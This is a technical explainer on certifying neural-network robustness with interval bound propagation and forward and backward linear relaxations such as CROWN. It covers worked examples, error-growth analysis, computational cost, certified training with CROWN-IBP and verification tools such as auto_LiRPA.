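If all neurons are stable, every gap is zero and both linear passes are exact. On the smaller box with x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [1.9, 2.1], all four hidden neurons of the example network have positive inputs, so f = −27x₁ + 14x₂, which ranges over [−3.1, 5.1]. Both linear passes return this range, while IBP returns the wider [−5.5, 7.5]. Only the neurons outside the last hidden layer need to be stable, because gaps in the last hidden layer do not enter the sum.

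If none of the hidden neurons in the sum has a sign conflict, min(p, n) is zero for all of them. IBP's bounds may still be loose if an input reaches the output along paths of opposite sign, as in x − x. If all weights are non-negative, neither problem can occur. No neuron's value then decreases when an input increases, so its minimum and maximum lie at two corners of the box, and IBP computes both exactly.

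*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows when IBP is exact for two weight matrices with no activation between them. IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along all paths between them have the same sign. This severely restricts the weights. If the network has d inputs and d outputs and no weight is zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the combined matrix's d² entries, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

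### Width and depth in a linear network

The loss from IBP is easiest to estimate in a network without activations. Suppose that each input can move by ε in either direction. Mao and colleagues show that each output can then move by ε times the corresponding row sum of

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. IBP instead computes the row sums of

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|

The exact calculation multiplies first and removes the signs afterwards, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP removes the signs first.

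Now let every layer have n neurons, and draw all weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each entry of either matrix is a sum over n^(L−1) paths. In the IBP matrix all terms are positive, with an expected size of (σ√(2/π))^L each, so the entry is about n^(L−1) times that. In the exact matrix the signs are random and the sum grows only like the square root of the number of paths. Its standard deviation is σ^L n^((L−1)/2), and its expected absolute value is about √(2/π) times as much. Dividing the two results shows that the IBP interval is wider than the exact range by a factor of about

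(2n/π)^((L−1)/2)

For n = 256 and L = 2 the factor is 12.8. The scale σ cancels, so smaller initial weights do not help.

This estimate is a lower bound on the ratio of the expected widths. With all the other matrices held fixed, each exact entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to the length of a random vector, and the mean length of such a vector is at most its root-mean-square length.

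For L = 2, Mao and colleagues derive the ratio exactly. They call the exact width divided by the IBP width the tightness, and for random weights it equals

√π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. At n = 256 this makes the IBP interval 12.78 times too wide, against 12.77 from the estimate. At n = 500, the width of the penultimate layer in a convolutional network popular in this field, the tightness is 0.056, which corresponds to a factor of about 18. For deeper networks they prove a weaker guarantee, which counts one such factor for every two weight matrices instead of one for every matrix after the first.

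| Weight matrices L, width 256 | Estimated factor | Factor guaranteed by Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 163 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 163 |
| 7 | 4.3 million | 2,100 |

The two columns do not conflict, since both are lower limits.

For two-layer ReLU networks with large n, Mao and colleagues find the tightness higher by a factor of √2. Halving the width would have the same effect, which fits the fact that about half of the neurons are inactive at random weights. Their measurements on convolutional networks confirm that, before training, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. This also fits what *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, that training with IBP can be sensitive to its settings because the bound is very imprecise at the start.

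### How relaxation errors grow

In a linear network, the forward and backward linear passes both give the exact bounds, so the factors above measure only how much looser IBP is than either of them. But a similar calculation applies to the gaps between the two linear passes.

Take the parallel lines of Fast-Lin, with slope s and vertical distance t between them at an unstable neuron. In the forward pass, the gap Gⱼ of neuron j is

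Gⱼ = sⱼ Σ|Wⱼᵢ|Gᵢ + tⱼ

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies the earlier gaps by the absolute values of its weights and then adds new gaps. In the backward pass, neuron i adds |cᵢ|tᵢ to the gap between the output's upper and lower functions, where cᵢ is the neuron's accumulated coefficient. The backward pass therefore takes the absolute value only after multiplying along each path and summing over all paths.

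On the example network with the intermediate bounds used so far, the distance t at a₁ has weight 5.5 in the forward result and 1.5 in the backward result. For a₂, both weights are 2.75 because its contributions do not conflict.

The estimate for linear networks also applies here if the weights are random and the slopes are equal. If m weight matrices lie between a relaxation and the output, the relaxation's error counts about (2n/π)^((m−1)/2) times as much in the forward pass as in the backward pass. In the last hidden layer, m is 1 and the factor is 1, consistent with the lack of gain there. One layer earlier, at width 256, the factor is again 12.8. Trained weights are not random, so the estimate shows roughly how the advantage scales but does not predict its size for a particular network.

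In an appendix to *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about the difference between the coefficients of the upper and lower functions. The forward pass multiplies this difference by |W| at each layer, so it can grow quickly when the rows of W have norms above 1, which they say generally holds in feed-forward layers. The backward pass multiplies by W, whose positive and negative entries tend to cancel.

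The argument is a heuristic, and its formula for the forward pass is incomplete. The difference starts at zero because both functions equal the input there, and the printed formula only multiplies the difference, so it would stay zero. A full version needs a term for the new difference that arises wherever the two lines at a neuron have different slopes. The corrected formula still multiplies by |W|, and the conclusion that backward bounds tend to be tighter still holds. Shi and colleagues' experiments on transformers agree with this conclusion.

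*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) gives an upper limit on the error of the backward pass. For parallel lines, the certified lower bound falls short of the true minimum by at most the sum of |cᵢ|tᵢ over all relaxed neurons. Wide relaxations therefore add little error where the accumulated coefficients are small. On the example network, the sum is 31.5 + 4.4 + 17.7, or about 53.6. The backward pass with parallel lines gives −56.2 and the true minimum is −33, so the actual error is 23.2. The limit is more than twice the actual error because it assumes that every relaxation is at its worst for the same input.

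Tang also examines the smallest possible case, a single ReLU neuron with weight vector w. Parallel lines give the exact maximum of its output but not the exact minimum. The lower line falls to sl, which is negative, although a ReLU never returns less than 0. If the centre of the input box is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected error at the lower end is at least

(Φ(q) − ½)(q − 1/q)‖w‖₂, with q = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

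where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. This is informative only when q exceeds 1. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ reaches √d when d inputs have weights of equal size, so neurons that draw on many inputs lose most. A lower line of slope 0 would give the exact minimum for this one neuron.

### How the slope can make the bound worse than IBP

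Parallel lines give −56.2, slightly worse than IBP's −56. CROWN's area-minimising rule, which sets the lower slope to 1 when u exceeds |l| and to 0 otherwise, does worse still on this network.

Keep the intermediate bounds from the forward pass with slope 0. The rule then gives slope 1 to both neurons of the first hidden layer and slope 0 to z₁. The backward pass again reaches

f ≥ −(3/2)a₁ + (11/4)a₂ − 63/2

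The coefficient on a₂ is positive, so a₂ takes its lower line. With slope 0 that line was 0, and now it is h₂. The bound becomes

f ≥ −10x₁ + (81/8)x₂ − 287/8

which has its minimum at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, where it equals −66. At that input h₂ is −10, so the bound counts a₂ as −10 although a₂ is never negative.

This is consistent with the proof that the backward pass is never looser than the forward pass. With the same lines, forward linear propagation gives −69.3, so the backward pass still gains 3.3. Both results are worse than IBP, which cuts off negative values at every ReLU.

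The harm grows when the same rule also determines the intermediate bounds. For z₂ = 2a₁ + a₂, the lower lines give 2h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + 6x₂, whose minimum over the box is −8, so z₂ now counts as unstable. IBP gives a lower bound of 0. The interval for z₁ widens from [−36, 28] to [−40, 38.7], which makes its relaxation wider too. With both changes, the final bound falls to −78.

| Method | Intermediate bounds | Lower bound on f |
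|---|---|---|
| IBP | its own | −56 |
| Backward, slope 0 | forward linear, slope 0 | −42 |
| Backward, parallel lines | forward linear, slope 0 | −56.2 |
| Backward, CROWN's rule | forward linear, slope 0 | −66 |
| Backward, CROWN's rule | linear, CROWN's rule | −78 |

Slope 1 can still help because it preserves a neuron's dependence on the input. Let z range over [−1, 9] and let f = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 1) + 1. The second neuron is stable, so f equals ReLU(z) − z and its minimum is 0. Slope 1 gives f ≥ z − z = 0, which is exact. Slope 0 gives f ≥ −z ≥ −9, the same bound as IBP. The best slope depends on what else in the bound varies with z, which a rule based only on l and u cannot take into account.

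One remedy is to intersect the linear bounds with those of IBP. Both are valid, so a verifier can keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound for every neuron. Tang uses this in a general algorithm called IBP-Lin. At each layer it computes interval bounds, optionally adds a backward pass over a chosen number of layers, and keeps the tighter results, so its output bounds are never looser than IBP's. In the example, intersecting restores the original interval for z₁ and the lower bound of 0 for z₂, which returns the backward result to −66. A final intersection at the output raises it to −56, the same bound that IBP gives alone.

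The other remedy is slope 0, which gives −42 here and comes with a guarantee. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, prove that IBP is linear propagation with constant lines, ReLU(l) below and ReLU(u) above. They also show that lines closer to the activation over the whole input range can only tighten the result. Slope 0 with the usual upper line is at least as close as the constant lines everywhere. It follows that, with slope 0 throughout,

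IBP ≤ forward linear and IBP+Backward ≤ Forward+Backward ≤ full backward propagation

where each name stands for the lower bound that the method certifies. The theorem does not rank forward linear propagation against IBP+Backward.

Under CROWN's rule this ordering can fail, partly because better intermediate bounds may lead the rule to choose a worse slope. If an improved bound narrows a neuron's input range from [−10, 9] to [−8, 9], the lower slope changes from 0 to 1, and the lower line's value at −8 drops from 0 to −8. If the lower slope is always 0, narrower ranges can only help. A verifier can also run the final pass once with each rule and keep the tighter bound. The best slope for a neuron may lie between 0 and 1, but finding it requires optimisation.

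### Networks trained with IBP

Researchers had seen this failure on real networks before Lyu and colleagues explained it. CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but it often gave very loose bounds on networks trained with IBP. IBP training adjusts the weights so that constant lines give good bounds. CROWN replaces some of those lines with a lower line of slope 1, which lies below 0 on part of the range, and IBP training does not keep that line's error small.

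Lyu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with IBP at a perturbation of 8.8/255 per pixel and verified at 8/255. The verified error is the percentage of images for which a method cannot prove that the classifier's output is correct under every allowed perturbation. A higher margin bound is better.

| Method | Verified error, CROWN's rule | Mean margin bound, CROWN's rule | Verified error, slope 0 | Mean margin bound, slope 0 |
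|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (uses no slope) | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| IBP+Backward | 85.66% | −12.016 | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| Forward linear | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| Forward+Backward | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

With CROWN's rule, the methods that also use it for the hidden neurons perform very badly, as they do on a smaller scale in the example network. IBP+Backward is less affected because its intermediate bounds come from IBP and only the last pass uses the poor slopes. Changing the slope to 0 fixes the problem for all three methods, as the theorem guarantees, but even the best of them then lowers the verified error by only 0.12 percentage points compared with IBP. Full backward propagation is missing because it needed more than 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

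According to Lyu and colleagues, the gain is small because most neurons in such a network are dead, meaning that their inputs are never positive in the region. For a dead neuron, IBP's constant lines are both 0, which is exact, so a linear pass cannot improve them. In a normally trained network, they found that more than 95% of the neurons were unstable and that the linear methods were tighter than IBP by several orders of magnitude. On a normally trained classifier for handwritten digits, CROWN's rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image, IBP+Backward 0.011, forward linear propagation 0.027, Forward+Backward 0.032 and full backward propagation 0.25.

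Experiments with the leaky ReLU support the explanation. This activation returns 0.01z instead of 0 for negative z, so a neuron with only negative inputs still passes on a small linear signal, which IBP bounds loosely and a linear pass bounds exactly. On IBP-trained networks with this activation, Forward+Backward with slope 0 lowered the verified error from 52.02% to 47.26% at 2/255. At 8/255 it lowered the error only from 69.05% to 68.45%, still five times the reduction with the ordinary ReLU.

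The gain also depends on the weights that IBP training produces. Mao and colleagues define local tightness by comparing the exact width with the IBP width for a vanishingly small box around a given input. They measured it on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 after several kinds of training.

| Training method | Tightness, trained at 2/255 | Tightness, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
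| PGD, on misleading inputs found by search | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT, certified training without IBP | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R, with IBP as a weak regulariser | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR, with IBP on smaller boxes | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

After PGD training at 2/255, IBP intervals are about a thousand times too wide even for tiny boxes. After IBP training at 8/255, they exceed the exact width by little more than 2%, so no other method could narrow them much. These tighter intervals come with lower accuracy. At 2/255, the IBP-trained network classified 63.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.2% for the PGD-trained network.

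### Predicting the gain for a given network

The quickest way to check whether a backward pass could help is to run a forward linear pass and count the unstable neurons outside the last hidden layer. If there are none, a backward pass with the same lines will return the same bound. The count depends on the training, the size of the region and the quality of the bounds. Mao and colleagues put the unstable share at about 1% for the networks and perturbations usual in the literature, while Lyu and colleagues report 95% for normal training. Much of the difference presumably comes from training for robustness, though looser bounds would also raise the count.

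One can check whether IBP alone would be adequate by computing the margin's local tightness at the input of interest. This is a ratio whose numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient. The denominator is the output obtained by setting every input to 1, replacing all weights with their absolute values, dropping the biases, and keeping only the neurons that are active at the original input. On the example network at (1, 2), the ratio is 41/65, or about 0.63. Mao and colleagues compared the measure with exact results on a small network for handwritten digits, and the mean relative error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. A low value predicts a large gain from linear propagation over IBP. It does not measure the further gain from backward propagation, because it describes a vanishingly small box, which contains no unstable neurons.

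To get that further gain, a verifier can take one step back from the output. The products gⱼWⱼᵢ give p and n for each neuron in the second-to-last hidden layer, and the forward pass has already stored U and L. This step can raise the reported bound by at most the sum of min(p, n)(U − L) over those neurons, evaluated at the input where the forward lower function is smallest. In the example, this maximum is 14, and the backward pass attains it. If the step looks worthwhile, the verifier can continue back, stop at any layer and insert the forward functions there. Lyu and colleagues call this scheme Relaxed-CROWN and use it to limit computation on large networks. Even if the maximum for one step is small, gains may be larger further back, where more weight matrices separate the relaxations from the output.

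Comparing each linear interval with the IBP interval for the same neuron is a useful check. If the linear interval extends beyond the IBP interval, as it does with the −8 for z₂, the chosen slopes have loosened the bound. This cannot happen in exact arithmetic if every slope is 0, so an excess larger than rounding error would then indicate a mistake in the code.

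## Choosing where the intermediate bounds come from

A backward pass for the output needs an interval for the input of every hidden activation. A verifier can take these intervals from IBP, from forward linear propagation, or from further backward passes, one for each hidden neuron. With slope 0 throughout, each source gives a final bound at least as tight as the previous one does, but usually takes more computation on image networks.

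### What each source costs

Xu and colleagues measure computation in multiples of r, the amount needed to evaluate the network once. IBP takes about 2r. Forward linear propagation keeps a coefficient for each of the Dx inputs that can vary, so every layer takes about Dx times as much computation. A backward pass keeps a coefficient for each of the Dy quantities it bounds and takes about Dy·r. Full backward propagation does this for N neurons, including both hidden neurons and outputs, and takes about N·r.

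The last column of the table applies these formulas to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and 10 classes. The classifier is assumed to have 20,000 hidden neurons, in layers of 8,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000.

| Method | Cost without constant factors | Multiple of r |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | r | 1 |
| IBP+Backward | Dy·r | 10 |
| Forward+Backward | (Dx + Dy)·r | 3,082 |
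| Full backward propagation | N·r | 20,010 |

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reaches the same result for L layers of n neurons and n_L outputs. One evaluation then takes about Ln² operations, and full backward propagation takes about Ln²(Ln + n_L), where Ln + n_L is N. With layers of equal width, the true count for full backward propagation is about half that, because a pass that starts at a hidden layer crosses only the layers before it.

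Running times can differ much less than these counts suggest. When Lyu and colleagues timed the methods on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, Forward+Backward took three times as long as IBP+Backward, whereas the formulas predict a factor of about 80. This is probably because a GPU processes many coefficients at once, as long as they fit in its memory. For the lower bounds alone, the backward passes for the second hidden layer of the assumed network need 6,000 × 8,000 = 48 million coefficients on the first layer's outputs, compared with 80,000 for the output's pass.

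A convolutional layer applies a small kernel across the image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a very large matrix that is mostly zeros. According to the 2019 training paper, GPUs had no efficient operation for combining two such matrices in a pass that starts at a hidden convolutional layer, so programs had to write at least one out in full or store it in a sparse format. A pass that starts at the output begins with a small dense matrix and can use transposed convolutions, which GPUs compute efficiently.

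### Few inputs or many outputs

Dx counts only the inputs that can vary. If an attacker can change only a 5-by-5-pixel patch, Dx is 75, and Forward+Backward takes 85r on the assumed network instead of 3,082r.

Other networks have few inputs to begin with. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) uses benchmarks that include networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Forward linear propagation through these networks takes about as much computation as IBP, so there is little reason to use IBP's intervals instead.

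Full backward propagation is also practical for very small networks. The ACAS Xu networks, built for aircraft collision avoidance, have 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons. Bounding all five outputs takes 5r with IBP+Backward, 10r with Forward+Backward and 305r with full backward propagation. MathWorks reproduces settings for this benchmark from Verified Intelligence, the group behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. The settings use full backward propagation, with a batch size of 1,000 so that the verifier can bound many small boxes in parallel.

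Forward propagation takes less computation when there are many outputs to bound. Suppose a verifier must bound all 3,072 values of an image that a generator produces from 100 numbers. Forward linear propagation alone takes 100r, while a single backward pass for all the outputs takes 3,072r. The comparison depends on the number of quantities to bound, not the size of the output layer. If the property concerns only the image's average brightness, the verifier can fold the averaging into the last weight matrix, which reduces Dy to 1.

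### When a better source changes nothing

On the example network, IBP+Backward and Forward+Backward both certify a lower bound of −42 and an upper bound of 24.29 on f. IBP and forward linear propagation give the same intervals for h₁, h₂ and z₁, and differ only on the upper bound of z₂, which is 32 with IBP and 24.29 with forward linear propagation. Since both give z₂ a lower bound of 0, its ReLU is stable either way and returns z₂ exactly. IBP+Backward and Forward+Backward therefore use the same lines in the backward pass.

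Full backward propagation with slope 0 also gives −42. The inputs of the first hidden layer are linear in x, so every method bounds them exactly. Only one layer of activations lies before the second hidden layer, so the forward and backward linear passes give the same bounds there if they use the same lines. Unless the slopes differ, full backward propagation can therefore improve on Forward+Backward only from the third hidden layer on.

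IBP+Backward and Forward+Backward give different upper bounds on f if we add a bias of −10 to z₂, so that z₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ − 10. IBP now bounds z₂ by [−10, 22] and forward linear propagation bounds it by [−10, 14.29], so the neuron is unstable under both. For the upper bound on f, the term −2 ReLU(z₁) again drops out, and backward propagation replaces ReLU(z₂) with its upper line, which is (22/32)(z₂ + 10) with IBP's interval and (10/17)(z₂ + 10) with the forward one. Since z₂ + 10 is at most 170/7, the upper bound is 16.7 with IBP+Backward and 14.29 with Forward+Backward, compared with 22 for IBP alone.

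A tighter interval thus improves the output bound only if it belongs to an unstable neuron, where it either narrows the relaxation or shows that the neuron is actually stable. In the original example, only the interval of z₁ matters. All three sources give it an upper bound of 28, but its true maximum is 22. Using 22, the same backward pass would certify a lower bound of −34.6 instead of −42, close to the true minimum of −33.

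### Skipping unnecessary passes

Stable neurons need no tighter intervals, so full backward propagation can skip many of its passes. LeCates and Wu do this in Luna, a C++ program for computing bounds that ran faster than the standard Python library in their tests. Luna first runs IBP through the whole network and classifies each neuron as stable or unstable. It then works back from the output, checking at each activation layer whether the IBP intervals are good enough.

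Luna skips the backward pass for the first linear layer, where IBP is exact because each input occurs only once in each sum. It also skips the pass for any layer in which IBP has found no unstable neurons. For each remaining layer, it runs a backward pass and stores the tighter intervals, then runs the final pass for the output after all the layers are done. A mode that uses less compute omits all the hidden layers' passes, which makes it IBP+Backward.

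Another shortcut applies when all the operations before a layer are affine (a matrix multiplication plus a bias). Across two consecutive affine layers, IBP is exact on every box only under the sign condition that Mao and colleagues proved, so LeCates and Wu are too broad in calling IBP exact whenever the preceding operations are all affine.

Their reason for leaving stable neurons alone also needs a correction. A stable neuron's IBP interval can be looser than the one a backward pass gives, although they infer from the neuron's exact relaxation that the two are equally tight. In the example network, z₂ is stable, yet IBP gives [0, 32] where a backward pass gives [0, 24.29]. Keeping the IBP interval is still harmless in a ReLU network, because the backward pass replaces a stable ReLU by z or by 0 and never uses the ends of the interval. The looseness would matter if a verifier restarted IBP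 from these intervals or reported them as results. It would also matter for a sigmoid, which is curved everywhere, so its relaxation always depends on the interval.

Bounding only the unstable neurons can make full backward propagation take less computation than Forward+Backward. In the assumed network, 12,000 neurons lie outside the first hidden layer. If 5% of them are unstable, full backward propagation needs 600 rows of coefficients for hidden neurons and 10 for the output. That is about a fifth of the computation for Forward+Backward, which must process all 3,072 inputs however few neurons are unstable. The two methods take the same amount of computation when 3,072 neurons are unstable, or about a quarter of the 12,000.

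How much this helps depends on how many neurons IBP can prove stable. In a normally trained network, IBP classifies almost every neuron in the later layers as unstable, so few can be skipped. Networks trained for certified robustness benefit most.

### What the tools offer

The auto_LiRPA library, which grew out of the work of Xu and colleagues, supports all these combinations. In its *API Usage*, IBP+Backward is called CROWN-IBP, full backward propagation is called CROWN, and Forward+Backward keeps its name. The library also has a "dynamic forward" mode, which can introduce new variables at nonlinear operations, much as a zonotope adds error terms. A user can run this mode alone or use it to compute the intermediate bounds and then finish with a backward pass.

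Users of auto_LiRPA can also supply intermediate bounds. The library can use them as they are, or it can compute its own and keep the tighter of the two for each neuron. It can also use the supplied bounds only to identify stable neurons and recompute the bounds for the rest. These options are useful when a verifier splits a box, because any bound that holds on the whole box also holds on its parts.

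α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier built on auto_LiRPA. For its MATLAB interface, MathWorks lists forward propagation, full backward propagation and the combination "forward+crown", which is Forward+Backward, along with versions that optimise the slopes. A separate interface gives access to auto_LiRPA itself, and there, according to MathWorks, the default is full backward propagation.

The Python library jax_verify has separate functions for IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and CROWN-IBP. Its *API Reference* also includes a function that returns the tighter of the IBP and Fast-Lin bounds, which helps when Fast-Lin's parallel lines give looser bounds than IBP. The project's front page, *jax verify*, also lists forward linear bounds.

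Airbus' *decomon package*, a library for Keras networks, documents three forward modes: "ibp", "affine" (forward linear propagation), and "hybrid", which propagates both kinds of bounds.

### Why certified training mixes the passes

IBP+Backward became widely known as a training method called CROWN-IBP. Certified training needs bounds for every training image at every step, so the amount of computation matters far more than in a single verification.

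Ordinary adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each image and trains on what it finds. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, can be written as

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where mᵢ is the margin over the wrong class i. The loss falls as any margin grows. Inserting certified lower bounds for the margins therefore gives a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the region.

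IBP is fast enough for this, but its bounds are so loose at the start that training can diverge. Full backward propagation gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation, and the 2019 paper conjectures that training on linear relaxations also restricts the weights too much when the perturbation ε is large. The paper compared CROWN-IBP with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method on a small network for handwritten digits, raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. With the older method, the weights of the second convolutional layer did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank while the verified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose little. The older method was also 8 times slower and used 4 times as much memory, even with random projections to speed it up.

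*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* therefore uses both bounds, each where it works best. Let L be the loss as a function of the margins m, and let m_IBP and m_Back be the lower bounds from IBP and from IBP+Backward. Training minimises the average over the images of

κ L(m) + (1 − κ) L((1 − β)m_IBP + βm_Back)

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, weighted by κ. The second term bounds the worst loss, because a weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound for any β between 0 and 1.

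Training begins with some epochs on unaltered images. Then ε rises gradually from 0 to its final value while β falls from 1 to 0. The tighter bound helps train the network while IBP is still too loose to be useful. By the end, the method is plain IBP training, so the weights adapt to the bound later used to certify the network. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, however, β stays at 1 throughout.

That adaptation is specific to IBP. On a four-layer network trained with IBP to classify handwritten digits, IBP gave a verified error of 10.68% at ε = 0.3, while CROWN with its own slope rule gave 65.26%. Lyu and colleagues later explained why CROWN's slopes fail here.

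### What CROWN-IBP achieved

The next table gives results for the largest network in the paper. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and the standard error is the error on unaltered images. For each method, the table shows results from the κ schedule with the lowest verified error.

| Data and ε | IBP, verified error | IBP, standard error | CROWN-IBP, verified error | CROWN-IBP, standard error |
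|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 1.08% | 2.24% | 1.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 2.12% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 2.74% | 12.06% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 39.22% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 58.43% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 68.97% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

The largest gain, nine points at 2/255, probably comes from both a better network and a tighter bound, because CROWN-IBP was used there for both training and certification. In the other rows, β ended at 0 and IBP was used for certification, so the gain comes from training alone. The result at 2/255 also matched the best earlier verified error from linear relaxations, 46.11%, with a lower standard error (28.48% against 31.72%).

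At 8/255, a search for harmful perturbations found errors on 65.42% of the test images. The network's true worst-case error is therefore between 65.42% and 66.94%, so a tighter verifier could improve the result by at most 1.52 points. At 2/255, the corresponding interval is 40.28% to 46.03%, which leaves more room for better bounds.

A higher κ at the end of training lowers the standard error and usually raises the verified error. At a verified error of 70% with ε = 8/255, the standard error was about 55% for IBP and about 45% for CROWN-IBP. The paper also varied the architecture and the number of epochs over which ε rises. When ε rose over few epochs, IBP without the loss on unaltered images failed to converge on some networks. CROWN-IBP gave consistently lower verified errors.

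### Training after CROWN-IBP

The backward pass in CROWN-IBP takes computation proportional to Dy·r, which is modest for 10 classes but heavy for 1,000. Xu and colleagues removed the factor Dy with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the last operation of the network and bounds it directly. Dy is then 1, and training takes about as much computation as with IBP. The backward pass bounds the sum of the exponentials inside the logarithm, using a straight line above each exponential, and takes the logarithm at the end. According to auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, loss fusion cuts training time by a factor of about 50 for image sets with 200 and 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues were the first to do this kind of training on image sets of that size.

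Fusion can also tighten the bound. Bounding each margin separately and then computing the loss is equivalent to replacing each exponential with a constant. Fusion uses a straight line instead, which is never looser than the constant over the same interval. This guarantee holds only if both methods use the same intermediate bounds. In practice, fusion takes the margins' intervals from IBP, so its bound can be tighter or looser.

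CROWN-IBP is still in use. It is the default in auto_LiRPA's basic training example, and the training code documented in ADA Research's *crown ibp model wrapper* has settings for the final value of β and for loss fusion.

Later methods, including SABR and IBP-R, try to avoid the tight constraints that IBP puts on a network. Mao and colleagues found that these two methods leave looser IBP intervals than plain IBP training does. The resulting networks are harder to certify with IBP, so the choice of intermediate bounds matters more when verifying them. The errors in the table date from 2019 and are not the current best. They show what mixing the passes added to IBP training at that time.

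### Which source to use

The table assumes ReLU networks and slope 0, or a final intersection with the IBP bounds.

| Situation | Source of the intermediate bounds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training with few classes | IBP | The backward pass adds only about Dy·r per image |
| Training with hundreds of classes | IBP, with loss fusion | Dy falls to 1 |
| Verifying a network trained with IBP | IBP | Its intervals are already nearly exact |
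| Fewer unstable neurons outside the first hidden layer than inputs that can vary | Backward passes for the unstable neurons | Tighter than forward linear propagation, and cheaper |
| Few inputs, many unstable neurons | Forward linear propagation | Its cost depends on the inputs, not on the neurons |
| Few inputs and a few hundred hidden neurons | Backward passes | The network is small enough to afford them |
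| Normally trained image network, enough memory | Backward passes | IBP's intervals are far too wide |
| The same network, too large for full backward propagation | Forward linear propagation if it fits, otherwise IBP | The final backward pass still recovers part of the loss |
| Few inputs, thousands of outputs to bound | Forward linear propagation, with no backward pass | A backward pass would cost Dy·r |
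| One part of a box that has already been bounded | Bounds from the whole box, tightened where a neuron is still unstable | They remain valid on every part |

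## What benchmarks show for feed-forward and convolutional networks

Measuring what a backward pass adds requires changing only the pass while keeping the network, input region, relaxations and hardware fixed. Published comparisons rarely do this. Most compare whole methods or tools, which also differ in their slopes, intermediate bounds and code quality. Many benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence about the direction of propagation than they seem.

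### What the usual measures hide

Researchers commonly report five measures. Bound width is the distance between the certified upper and lower bounds on an output. The share of unstable neurons is the fraction of ReLUs that still need a relaxation. The certified radius is the largest perturbation for which a method can prove the property. Researchers also count how many instances a method verifies from a fixed set, where an instance is one network with one input region and one property. The last measure is running time.

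On the example network, most of these measures give a different size for the same improvement. One example compares forward linear propagation with Forward+Backward, both with slope 0, on the property f + 45 > 0.

| Measure | Forward linear | Forward+Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on f | −56 | −42 |
| Bound width | 80.3 | 66.3 |
| Unstable neurons | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Certified radius around (0, 1) | 1.54 | 2.17 |
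| Instances verified | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

To find the certified radius, we extend the box by ρ in each direction from its centre (0, 1). Once ρ exceeds 4/7, both neurons in the first hidden layer are unstable, the forward lower bound is −8 − 24ρ, and the backward lower bound is −6 − 18ρ. The forward bound falls to −45 at ρ ≈ 1.54, and the backward bound does so at ρ ≈ 2.17.

The backward pass narrows the bounds by 17% and enlarges the certified radius by 41%. The number of unstable neurons stays the same because the final pass bounds only the output. The number of verified instances depends on the threshold. For example, both methods would prove f + 60 > 0 but fail to prove f + 40 > 0. Width includes the looseness of both the upper and lower bounds, although a margin needs only the lower bound. Running time can include work unrelated to computing the bounds, such as starting the program.

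None of these measures detects an invalid bound, because a bug that makes intervals too narrow would also reduce the width, enlarge the radius and raise the instance count.

### Zonotopes against DeepPoly

On a plain ReLU network with a box as input, DeepZ computes the same bounds in exact arithmetic as Fast-Lin, even though DeepZ pushes zonotopes forward and Fast-Lin runs backward. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines, and the resulting zonotope gives the same output bound as a backward pass with the same lines and intermediate bounds. The same argument applies to every hidden neuron, layer by layer, so the intermediate bounds also agree. Comparing DeepZ with DeepPoly, which runs backward, is therefore not a direct test of forward against backward propagation.

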